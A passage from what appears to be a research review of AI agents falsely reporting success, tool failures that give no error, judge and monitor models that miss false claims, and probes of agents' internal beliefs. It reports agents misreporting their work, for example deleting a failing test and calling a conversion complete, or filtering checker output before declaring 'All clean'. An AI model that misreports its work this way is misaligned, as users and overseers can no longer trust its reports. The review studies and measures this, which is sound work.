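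False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. This is consistent with an agent taking its own text as evidence, though a transcript cannot confirm that explanation.

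The low figure for telecom is harder to interpret. In those tasks the simulated customer can also use the phone and see its condition, so the customer may correct a false claim in the next message. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, and telecom is the only domain of this kind, with just 15 false successes.

AppWorld, the second benchmark, lets agents report their status explicitly, so their claims don't have to be inferred from phrases. The agents handle email, payments, music and shopping through software interfaces, and can write "success" or "fail" to a database at the end. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail". Of their 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, 1,425 (75.8%) ended with the agent writing "success". The share ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. All four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, are old, so the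 overall figure is a poor guide to current agents. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, so 71% of their success claims were false.

Three other studies have counted success claims in failed runs. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) found them in 64 of 71 failed runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on tasks spread across phones, computers and smart homes, and 58.3% of the failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine systems write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. The agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and the study compared this claim with the result from a hidden checking program.

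| Study | Task | Failed runs that ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | Customer service (τ²-bench) | 616 of 1,730 (36%) |
| Advani | Personal apps (AppWorld), runs with an explicit status | 1,425 of 1,879 (76%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Desktop computer | 64 of 71 (90%) |
| Li and colleagues | Phones, computers and smart homes | 58% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Simulated robot arms | 74 of 491 (15%) |

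The percentages depend heavily on how runs can end. In CodeActionBench, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without a claim, mostly because the agent ran out of tool calls or simulated time. In about half of the other 146, the agent claimed success. It reported failure in only two of the 175 successful attempts that ended in a claim.

CodeActionBench also includes some of the newest models in these records. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts. It correctly reported 14 of these failures, claimed success in three and made no claim in three. Claude Opus 5 failed 38 attempts in one software setup and claimed success in 13 of them. In another, it failed 41 and claimed success in 11. When Astra claimed success, it was right 54 times out of 57, compared with 36 out of 49 for Opus 5 in the first setup. The numbers are small, and each system attempted the same 25 fixed scenes three times, but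 the results suggest that better agents can also be better at recognizing failure.

Li and colleagues also sorted the false declarations by cause, and few of them resemble the failed patch. In the largest group, 45%, the agent had produced a file or setting with the wrong content. In another 26%, it had worked on every device involved but left conditions unmet on at least two of them. In the runs most like the patch, the agent tried to save, send or submit something and declared completion without checking again, though the result did not exist. The share of such runs was highest for GPT-5.5, at 19.7% of its false declarations. A count of false successes therefore overstates how often an agent is wrong about whether its last change took effect.

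### Claims that the agent's own transcript does not support

The agent had no evidence against its claim after the failed patch, but in other cases an agent's history already contains that evidence. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, then checked the transcripts to see which files they had opened. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final response or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

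The same problem occurs outside benchmarks, in milder and more varied forms. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 work reports sampled from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The study compared each claim with the transcript preceding the report. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the transcript or went beyond what it established.

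In one of their cases, an agent made a false report after a series of successful actions. It had to deliver merged changes to an open pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a project. The pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, and pushed the result to a new branch in the main project instead. It then reported "Done," although the pull request had not received the changes.

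The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent inspected the pull request and pushed again under the branch name it expected, which had no effect. It eventually found it had been pushing to the main project instead of the fork. It connected to the fork, pushed the merge there, and checked that the pull request now pointed to the merge and had no conflicts. Judged only by their local goals, the merge, the tests and the first push were all correct. The agent was wrong about where the pull request got its code, which a passing test could not reveal.

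Agents can also remove the evidence themselves. In another case, an agent filtered a code checker's output to show only lines containing "Checked". The line it saw gave the number of files and ended in "No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Yang and colleagues note that the same summary line can appear alongside error messages, which the filter would have hidden. As with an agent that keeps only its notes, a transcript shortened this way may look the same whether or not the agent's claim is true.

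The errors behind the 37% figure vary widely in severity, and some are as minor as a wrong file count. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for severe cases in 8,600 real coding sessions, some of them also from SWE-chat, and found serious misrepresentation of success in around 2%. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted every report with an unsupported claim, while Zhang counted only sessions with severe ones.

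### Completing a task and reporting it

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and fail to notice that it has succeeded. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured both mistakes in simulated houses. The agent sees one camera image per step and receives no signal that an action worked. It must end each episode with a report, such as "success" or "open", which a program compares with the hidden state of the house. Chen and colleagues give one score for reaching the required state and another for reaching it and reporting it correctly.

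Agents that reach the required state about equally often can differ in how often they also report correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 40.4% and 39.9% of 1,000 episodes, but Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1% and InternVL in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly by moving around the house. A benchmark that requires a correct report would score these episodes the same as those in which the agent never found the lamp.

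Other models reported success too readily. GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of its episodes with a false report, and Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% that way. Across ten models, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the state or may use the report as a default way to leave the episode, but they say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

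Some episodes test belief more directly, because the agent only has to look at an object and report its state, such as whether it is on or off. GPT-5.4 left the house in the required state in 92.8% of these episodes but reported correctly in only 72.0%. The reporting errors cannot come from a failed attempt to change the object, because the task requires no change.

More information about actions helped only some models. When Chen and colleagues told agents whether they were too far from an object or their path was blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correctly reported completions rose by 13 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose by only 0.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it ran out of steps more often.

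### Why judge models missed false successes

Developers often ask a second language model to read a transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on τ²-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence, and Advani used these to measure how well the judge separated false successes from real ones. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

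The judges did poorly partly because they relied on the agent's wording. Three of them gave failed runs a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the closing message was confident than when it admitted failure. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640, the best result of all. But the judges still did poorly without that message, so wording cannot be the whole explanation. When Sonnet was given the task specification, which listed the expected actions, its AUROC was only 0.632. It could have compared that list with the agent's tool calls, so missing information was not its main problem.

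Advani also reports that judges reached an AUROC of at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but this result is less informative because the test set contained only failed runs. The agent claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. A perfect judge would rate every run as failed, and if it were equally confident each time, its AUROC would be 0.5.

Simple text classifiers did better on τ²-bench. Advani trained a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs in each run to separate false successes from real ones. On tasks absent from the training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for a much larger neural classifier. The signal extends beyond the phrases used for labelling. On randomly split data, another word-count classifier scored 0.934 using only the closing message and 0.924 using everything else.

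These classifiers do not inspect the database either. Like a score that reflects only a tool's failure rate, they may learn which kinds of request tend to go wrong. They also transfer poorly. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged at most 0.70. On AppWorld, a classifier reached 0.95 using only the sequence of app calls, but it separated failed runs that wrote "success" from failed runs that wrote "fail", which a developer could tell from the status field.

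In practice, a classifier would choose runs for a person to review. If it flags a tenth of the runs, it catches 72% of false successes, and half of the runs it flags are false successes. Advani compares this 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of the false successes in its test runs if it flagged a tenth of those runs. AUROC does not depend on these proportions, so the classifiers' advantage on that measure still holds.

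A newer model with a more specific task did much better. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a work report with the transcript, using their list of common errors as a guide. It found 87% of the claims they had labelled unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged had that label. When they asked the same model to find unfaithful claims without the list, the figures were 60% and 79%. The guided version had an advantage, because the people who wrote its list had also defined the labels. It can also only catch errors that show up in the transcript, so it could miss a silent failure like that of the patch.

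### False beliefs, closing habits and misreporting

Most of these studies report no token probabilities, so readers cannot tell how a confidence score would have behaved. The wording of a message cannot replace those probabilities, because agents can write the same words with different levels of confidence. Suppose two agents both write "Your refund has been processed." The first gave this message a probability of 0.95 and checking the database again 0.05, while the second gave them 0.55 and 0.45. Their transcripts are identical, even though their action entropies are 0.29 and 0.99 bits. Researchers would also need scores from successful runs, in which agents use much the same words, to test whether the score separates false claims from true ones.

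A false claim also does not establish a false belief, since an agent may habitually report success whatever has happened. Advani excluded two AppWorld agent designs because they wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". Neither that status nor a high probability for the word "success" would be evidence of what the agents believed.

An agent may also misreport something it has already recognized. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had to convert a set of tests and deleted one that was failing. Its reasoning mentions the deletion, but the summary it gave the user moments later presents the conversion as complete.

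The Gemini CLI case is clearer evidence of a false belief, because moving the files made sense only if the directory existed. Most transcripts end with the agent's claim, so they contain no later action that could indicate whether the agent believed it. Also, no one controlled what the agents saw beforehand, whereas researchers can do so by making a tool fail on purpose.

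## Experiments in which tools fail without an error message

Researchers can give an agent a false belief by changing what a tool does or returns, then record what the agent does next. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind, gave language models a faulty calculator that returned wrong answers without an error message. The models often accepted those answers. However, they only had to accept or reject a single output when asked, whereas an agent has to notice a problem unprompted in the middle of a task.

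### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. The study compared a reasoning version, which deliberates before it answers, with an ordinary "instruct" version in each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The Claude pair is one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with thinking turned on or off. The three pairs ran 1,920 trials, each with one fault or none. The analysis covers 1,694 of these, because the fault never fired in the other 226.

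A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each produce an explicit error. The fourth fault corrupts the returned value. It changes a number by 20 to 60%, drops an element from a list, or alters a field. The call succeeds and leaves the environment in the correct state, but the output is wrong. This is the reverse of the earlier file edit, where the tool's output looked normal but the file was wrong.

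Kraishan measured noticing, replanning, and recovery separately. An agent notices a fault if it treats the result as a problem in its next message, replans if its next action differs from the failed one, and recovers if the environment ends in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.

| Condition | Noticed a problem | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
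| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit errors overall and 58.8% of wrong values. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at the same median step, so timing cannot explain the gap in how often agents noticed them. The 58.8% figure is imprecise because the experiment had only 24 tasks (the 95% interval runs from 45.7% to 71.2%). It also overstates how well agents detected wrong values, because they reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded normally. If false alarms are equally common among corrupted results, the agents actually detected about 44% of the wrong values, (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), and 88% of the explicit errors.

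The last figure in the table, 63.3%, is how often two fault-free runs of the same model and task ended in the same state. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The figure for wrong values may overstate how well agents coped, because the corruption left the environment intact. An agent could tell the user the wrong account balance and still count as recovered.

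Agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed a fault (55.6% of trials) or not (55.7%). But this comparison pools different types of fault, some easier to notice and some easier to recover from. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. When Kraishan also held the model fixed, the odds ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

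A language model labelled whether each agent had noticed a problem, based on one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next. It was not told whether the trial contained a fault. As a check, Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand. The model had also labelled 92 of these, and the two agreed on 85.9% of them (κ = 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kraishan also tried to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that explained it away, but dropped the distinction after κ reached only 0.47. An agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it counts as not noticing.

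### Whether the history contained the evidence

The 58.8% would be more informative if Kraishan's results separated the errors an agent could notice from those it could not. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is plainly wrong, and so is a list that has lost an item since the agent last read it. But a share price that is 30% too high may not conflict with anything in the history, and then no agent could notice the error without making another call.

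He, Dong and colleagues (2026) do separate them in *SSCBench*. They ran five models on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench and recorded two moments in each run: when evidence against the injected fault first reached the agent, and when the agent first used the affected information. One of their faults closely resembles the failed patch. The tool drops a change to a flight reservation but returns "success", and only re-reading the reservation shows that nothing changed. *RECEIPT* (2026) calls a command that does this a "false return".

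| Injected fault | Evidence against it before first use | Runs that relied on the false information |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight dated too early for the trip | In the same tool output | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | In the same tool output | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | In a product record already seen | 15 of 25 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | None yet | 32 of 33 |
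| Dropped reservation change | In the reservation, which the agent re-read | 17 of 57 |
| Dropped reservation change | None yet | 84 of 84 |

In 84 of the 141 runs with a dropped change, the agent acted on the word "success" or passed it on to the user before seeing the unchanged reservation. As expected, it treated the change as real in all 84, because its history was the same as after a change that worked. In the other 57 runs, the agent re-read the reservation first, and it avoided the mistake in 40 of them.

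Models differed greatly in whether they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna re-read it first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false acknowledgement of success once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never re-read it in 30 runs and relied on the false acknowledgement every time. Nothing in Luna's history indicated a failure, so it must check successful changes about as often, and its re-reading is not a sign of doubt about these particular changes. Re-reading also depends on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to re-read the reservation, four models together relied on the false acknowledgement in all 115 runs, up from 76.

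In all 149 runs, the agent used the false return date, even though it fell before the outbound flight, which was still in the tool output. Agents sometimes ignore even their own checks. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examines 21 false reports that a file was in place. In six, the agent had looked at the destination, found nothing and reported completion anyway. In another four, it had mistaken the total size of the parent directory for evidence of the file.

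Truncated data is harder to catch because what remains is correct. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected faults into 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer that the agent stated as fact. In one run, the agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, only 15.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, and in 78.1% the agent gave no answer or reported that the data was unavailable.

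To check that the returned content made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the moment of failure fixed and varied only the output. Partial data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for an explicit denial. They also tested a monitor that compares an agent's answer with the tool outputs, but it reduced false answers after truncation only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts after an error appears, and truncation produces none. The comparison also finds no mismatch when an agent receives half the rows and sums them correctly.

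An agent may still be able to get the missing evidence with one more tool call. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the source tables unchanged, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. Across 118 tasks, this lowered the success of GPT-based agents by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software around the model. Attempting the task again was a strong remedy when only the first result was false, but when later results could also be false, agents kept adopting wrong answers after checking.

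An explicit error can also leave the state of the environment unknown. In a case from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a payment went through but the app returned a server error. In one attempt the agent checked its past payments before deciding what to do, but in another it sent the money again, which cost the user an extra $200. The app would have returned the same error if the payment had failed, so the agent could not know the balance from the error alone.

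### Screens that do not change

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the test that most closely matches a page failing to load. They took recorded runs of agents in simulated workplaces and websites, found steps where an action should have changed the page, and replaced the next observation with a copy of the previous one. A model then had to choose the next action. Its history contained evidence of the failure, because the page was identical before and after the action.

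The models carried on as if the action had worked in 20.5% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 56.4% (two Llama models with 70 billion parameters). In a similar failure from an actual run, an agent tried to switch from one colleague's chat to another's. The first chat stayed open, and the agent sent the first colleague the password message meant for the second.

Another model, o4-mini, assigned the scores, and it matched human labels in 75.6% of 160 cases drawn from the whole benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also chose steps where a mistake would matter, so the rates do not show how often agents miss unchanged pages in ordinary use. All the models are now old.

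Later work has tried to make screen agents check whether their actions worked. The agent in *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) must state at each step whether its previous action succeeded, and it follows a separate procedure when the screen has not changed. Two of the agents in *GUITester* (2026), which had no such explicit checks, repeated the same action on unresponsive elements until a rule ended the run.

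An unchanged screen does not prove that an action failed, however. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example of choosing a colour in a drawing program, which may change nothing visible until the agent draws a line. The agent's picture of the screen may also be wrong or out of date. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to evidence that did not match the live screen.

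### Reasoning and warnings

The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning helps. In Kraishan's matched pairs, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than instruct models from the same family, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points. The DeepSeek reasoning model had a separate handicap because it sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which the software did not execute.

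Kaynar and colleagues found that written reasoning helped. When the same agents acted without it, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of all faulty runs and from 38% to 52% after truncation. This result and Kraishan's can both be right, because Kaynar and colleagues changed whether a given model wrote out its reasoning, while Kraishan's DeepSeek and Qwen pairs compared separately trained models. In the Claude pair, where only the thinking setting differed, the gap in noticing was 6.2 points and did not hold up in every analysis. A reasoning model may also detect a problem without mentioning it in the text that the judge reads.

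Warnings also have mixed results. According to Kraishan, a short disclaimer improved detection in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. But when Kraishan's own prompt asked both versions of Claude to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, they noticed 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without this line. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. False answers fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied access, but went from 38% to 40% after truncation. An agent can't follow such an instruction if it doesn't know that data is missing.

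### Recovery from silent failures

A longer warning had a larger effect in ToolMaze, the benchmark presented in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 400 tasks has one version without faults and four faulty versions, in which the failure is either explicit or silent and either disappears after the first call or persists. A silent failure returns the right format but wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. An agent counts as recovering if it retries successfully, finds another route or correctly gives up on an impossible task.

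The nine models recovered far less often from silent failures than from explicit ones, even with a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. For failures that a retry would fix, the average recovery rate was 81% with an explicit error and about 28% without one. For persistent failures, the rates were 38% and about 18%. The average gap was 37 percentage points.

The benefit of the warning varied by model. When a tool failed silently and a retry would have fixed it, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks under the standard prompt and 43.25% with the warning, compared with 71.25% when no tool failed. MiniMax-M2.7 completed about 9% of tasks with or without the warning.

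These rates do not measure belief directly, since an agent may notice a failure but find no way around it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) gives evidence that this happens. Its monitor is a program that learns simple rules from normal runs, such as that a certain price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and appends a notice with the broken rule and a list of other tools the agent could use. On 80 hard ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, four models together completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the notice and 90 (28.1%) with it.

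Most of the measurable benefit came from the list of tools. In a separate test on two DeepSeek models, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. The test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the warning alone, but many of these runs evidently needed more than a warning that a result was suspect. Longer reasoning did not replace the notice either. Without the notice, the two models completed 27 of 160 runs whether or not they had an 8,192-token reasoning budget.

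The monitor also misses many faults, catching only about 46% of those modelled on real incidents. It flagged 25 of 30 violations in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. The corrupted value spread to later steps in roughly a fifth of the runs that Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace, and about two thirds of the runs where it spread still completed the task.

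### Token probabilities after a false tool result

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities after a deliberately false tool result. They showed a model images of objects, along with text that replaced an object detector's output. The object was always in the image, but the text reported that the detector had either found it with high confidence or found nothing. They then measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the object was visible.

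The correct answer's average probability was 0.993 after the true report and 0.142 after the false one. If the model gave no weight to answers other than "yes" and "no", the wrong answer therefore had an average probability of 0.858 after the false report. These token probabilities do express a belief about the environment, because the question asks about the environment. After the false report, the model was fairly confident in a falsehood, even though it still had the image.

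When the model was prompted to distrust tools that contradict the image, its average probability of "yes" after the false report was 0.461. That average does not show whether the model was unsure about each object or sure of the right answer for some and the wrong answer for others. A confidence threshold would flag the unsure answers but miss the confident wrong ones.

Ordinary tool errors had a weaker effect. Liu and colleagues also asked an agent for its best answer just before and just after real tool calls. When the tool was wrong and the agent had been right before the call, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. The estimate is rough because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the calls.

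No published experiment appears to have tracked an agent's action-token probabilities or stated confidence through a multi-step run, before and after a silent fault was injected. The only evidence from such runs is what the agent writes and does. Two related studies measure confidence without injecting a fault. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) argues that noisy search results inflate agents' certainty. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.598 for stated confidence on difficult coding tasks.

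The missing token probabilities would be most informative for faults like the impossible return date, where the history contains the contradiction. Recording them with the true date and again with the false one would show whether the contradiction lowers confidence even when the model uses the false date.

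## Experiments that measure or correct what an agent believes

To compare an agent's action probabilities with its belief, researchers need a separate measurement of the belief. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the environment, such as the agent's location, from the model's internal activations. They can also ask the model about the environment and read the probabilities of its possible answers. A stronger test is to change the description of the environment in the agent's history, or the environment itself, and see what the agent does next.

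### Reading an agent's position from its activations

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* examines 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. If it tries to move into a wall or the locked door, it stays where it is. At each of 3,194 decisions, the model receives the whole grid as text, including its own position, along with whether it has the key. It then reasons at length and chooses one of four directions.

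The researchers trained three probes, one each for the agent's position, the key and the door. They applied the probes to the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and to the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the action. Together the probes give a probability for each of the 142 possible states, and this distribution is the decoded belief. They trained the probes on 80% of the states and tested them on the rest.

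On the test states, the probes identified the exact position in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with about 2.6% by chance. The most probable position was within one cell of the true one in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after. Accuracy on the key fell from 100% to 89.5%.

To judge whether an action suits a belief, one also needs to know how much the agent values each outcome. The researchers estimated this by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that make the agent's observed choices most probable. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, $b$ for the decoded belief and $a_t$ for the action the agent took. The expected regret is the value the agent gives up, on average over its belief, compared with choosing the best action in every possible state. It splits into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

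$$R = \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[Q(s,a_t)],$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\bigl[\max_{a} Q(s,a)\bigr] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[Q(s,a)].$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the best action given the belief. $I$ is the value of perfect state information, the loss from having to choose without knowing the state. In the study's constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47 under its belief. The best action under that belief, moving up, has an expected value of 3.95. An agent that knew the state before choosing could expect 5.34. The belief-action gap is therefore 1.48, the value of information is 1.39, and the regret, their sum, is 2.87.

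| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Decoded belief entropy | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Like belief entropy, the other three quantities are averages over the agent's own belief, so they can't reveal that the belief is false.

### Action confidence and belief uncertainty

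To track how the choice of action developed, the researchers also cut the reasoning off at many points, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probabilities it gave the four moves. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. Judging from the reported scores, action entropy fell from about 1.3 bits to 0.2 over the same interval.

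The agent therefore became much surer of its move while its decoded belief became more spread out. If action probabilities reflected how well the agent knew its position, its belief should have become sharper as its move became nearly certain. The inequality between action entropy and belief entropy allows them to move in opposite directions, but there are several reasons to interpret the rise in belief entropy cautiously.

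The grid was fully visible, so a perfect reader of the prompt would have had zero belief entropy throughout. The decoded entropy must therefore come from how the model represents what it has read, or from the probes, rather than from doubt about a hidden fact like the contents of an unread file.

The rise in entropy after reasoning may well come from the probes, which became less accurate. The last tokens before an action may carry more information about the action than about the position, and a probe with less information about the position will spread its probabilities. The researchers checked this on the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was right both before and after reasoning, and entropy still rose, from 1.106 to 1.811. But the position probe was right on only 13.1% of test cases after reasoning, so at most about 100 of these decisions can come from the 762 in the test set. Nearly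 all the others involve states the probes had seen in training. On the test set, entropy rose only from 2.788 to 3.020.

Direct questions gave the opposite result. For 45 decisions, the researchers asked the model at many points in its reasoning whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The entropy of its answers averaged 0.392 bits before its preferred move stopped changing and 0.336 bits afterwards, while accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 83.0%. Because one measure of uncertainty rose and the other fell, the study doesn't establish that the agent became less sure of its surroundings.

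The two main results also come from different sets of decisions. The action probabilities cover 1,276 decisions in 95 runs, while the decoded entropies cover all 3,194. A stronger test would measure both quantities on the same decisions.

It is also uncertain whether the belief-action gap narrowed after reasoning. The researchers fitted one set of values to the agent's actions before reasoning and another to its actions afterward. The first set predicted 29.2% of unseen choices, and the second predicted 45.2%. An action that the values fail to predict tends to count as a gap, so the measured gap could shrink simply because the second set fits better.

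The better-supported finding is that the agent grew more confident in its move while its answers about the grid changed little. In the decisions with direct questions, the preferred move changed 682 times, and at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong at the same time in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

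### Wrong moves with a true belief

In three of the decisions the researchers examined closely, the agent walked into a wall. When they asked whether a wall blocked the direction it chose, the model correctly answered yes each time. The agent could make this mistake without a false belief about the wall, so correcting the model's answer would not have prevented it. The study does not report the action probabilities for these three moves, but they were probably confident errors too, because agents were usually confident by the end of their reasoning.

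Three cases are too few to show how common this is. The researchers asked about the wall separately from the original decision, and the question may have drawn the agent's attention to a cell it had overlooked when choosing. A model that can report a fact when asked may not have used that fact in its decision.

The same caution applies to probes, because they are trained to predict the true states and so learn whatever the activations reveal about the truth, which may include information the model doesn't use. To test whether decoded information controls the action, the researchers edited activations near the end of the reasoning. A probe-like classifier could predict from these activations how decided the agent was. But shifting the activations in the direction associated with a chosen move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as shifting them in a random direction. Replacing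 all the activations over up to twelve tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases.

Changing the reasoning text had a much larger effect. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The prompt still contained the correct grid, but the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move for that grid 0.13 to 0.17.

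Even one unsupported sentence could change the agent's confidence. Adding a sentence that said the current choice was correct raised that choice's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. When the sentence instead endorsed the second most likely move, the model usually switched to it. Even when the model's original move had a probability of at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. None of these sentences added information about the grid, so the text alone caused the changes in confidence. An agent that treats its own statements as evidence could raise its confidence in the same way.

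### Observations that do not change a belief

In the grid world, the model could work out its position from the prompt alone. The belief-inertia study, *Seeing Isn't Believing*, examines agents that have to update their beliefs as they carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated house described in text. An agent looking for a knife may read that there is one on the table, write that it still needs to find a knife, and then go to search a drawer.

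The researchers counted the runs in which an agent ignored such an observation. They compared an agent that only received instructions with agents trained on expert demonstrations or by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Successful runs with an ignored observation | Failed runs with an ignored observation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 10% | 20% |
| Trained on demonstrations | 7% | 77% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 7% | 70% |

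These figures from *Seeing Isn't Believing* count runs, not observations. A failed run often lasts longer than a successful one, which gives the agent more chances to overlook something. Ignoring observations may cause failure, but a long and difficult task could also lead the agent both to ignore observations and to fail.

To measure beliefs, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether the key was in the box, and read the scores from which the model computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The difference between the two scores, $\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}$, is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" over "no". Some questions invite one answer regardless of the facts, so the researchers subtracted the same difference for the question $q$ without any history:

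$$\beta(h,q) = \bigl[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\bigr] - \bigl[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing,q)\bigr].$$

They multiplied the result by 1 if the true answer was yes and by −1 if it was no, so a positive value means that the history moved the model towards the truth. Subtracting the no-history log-odds can make a right answer look like a false belief. If the knife is on the table and the model gives "yes" odds of 3 to 1 with the history and 4 to 1 without it, the value is $\ln 3 - \ln 4$, or −0.29.

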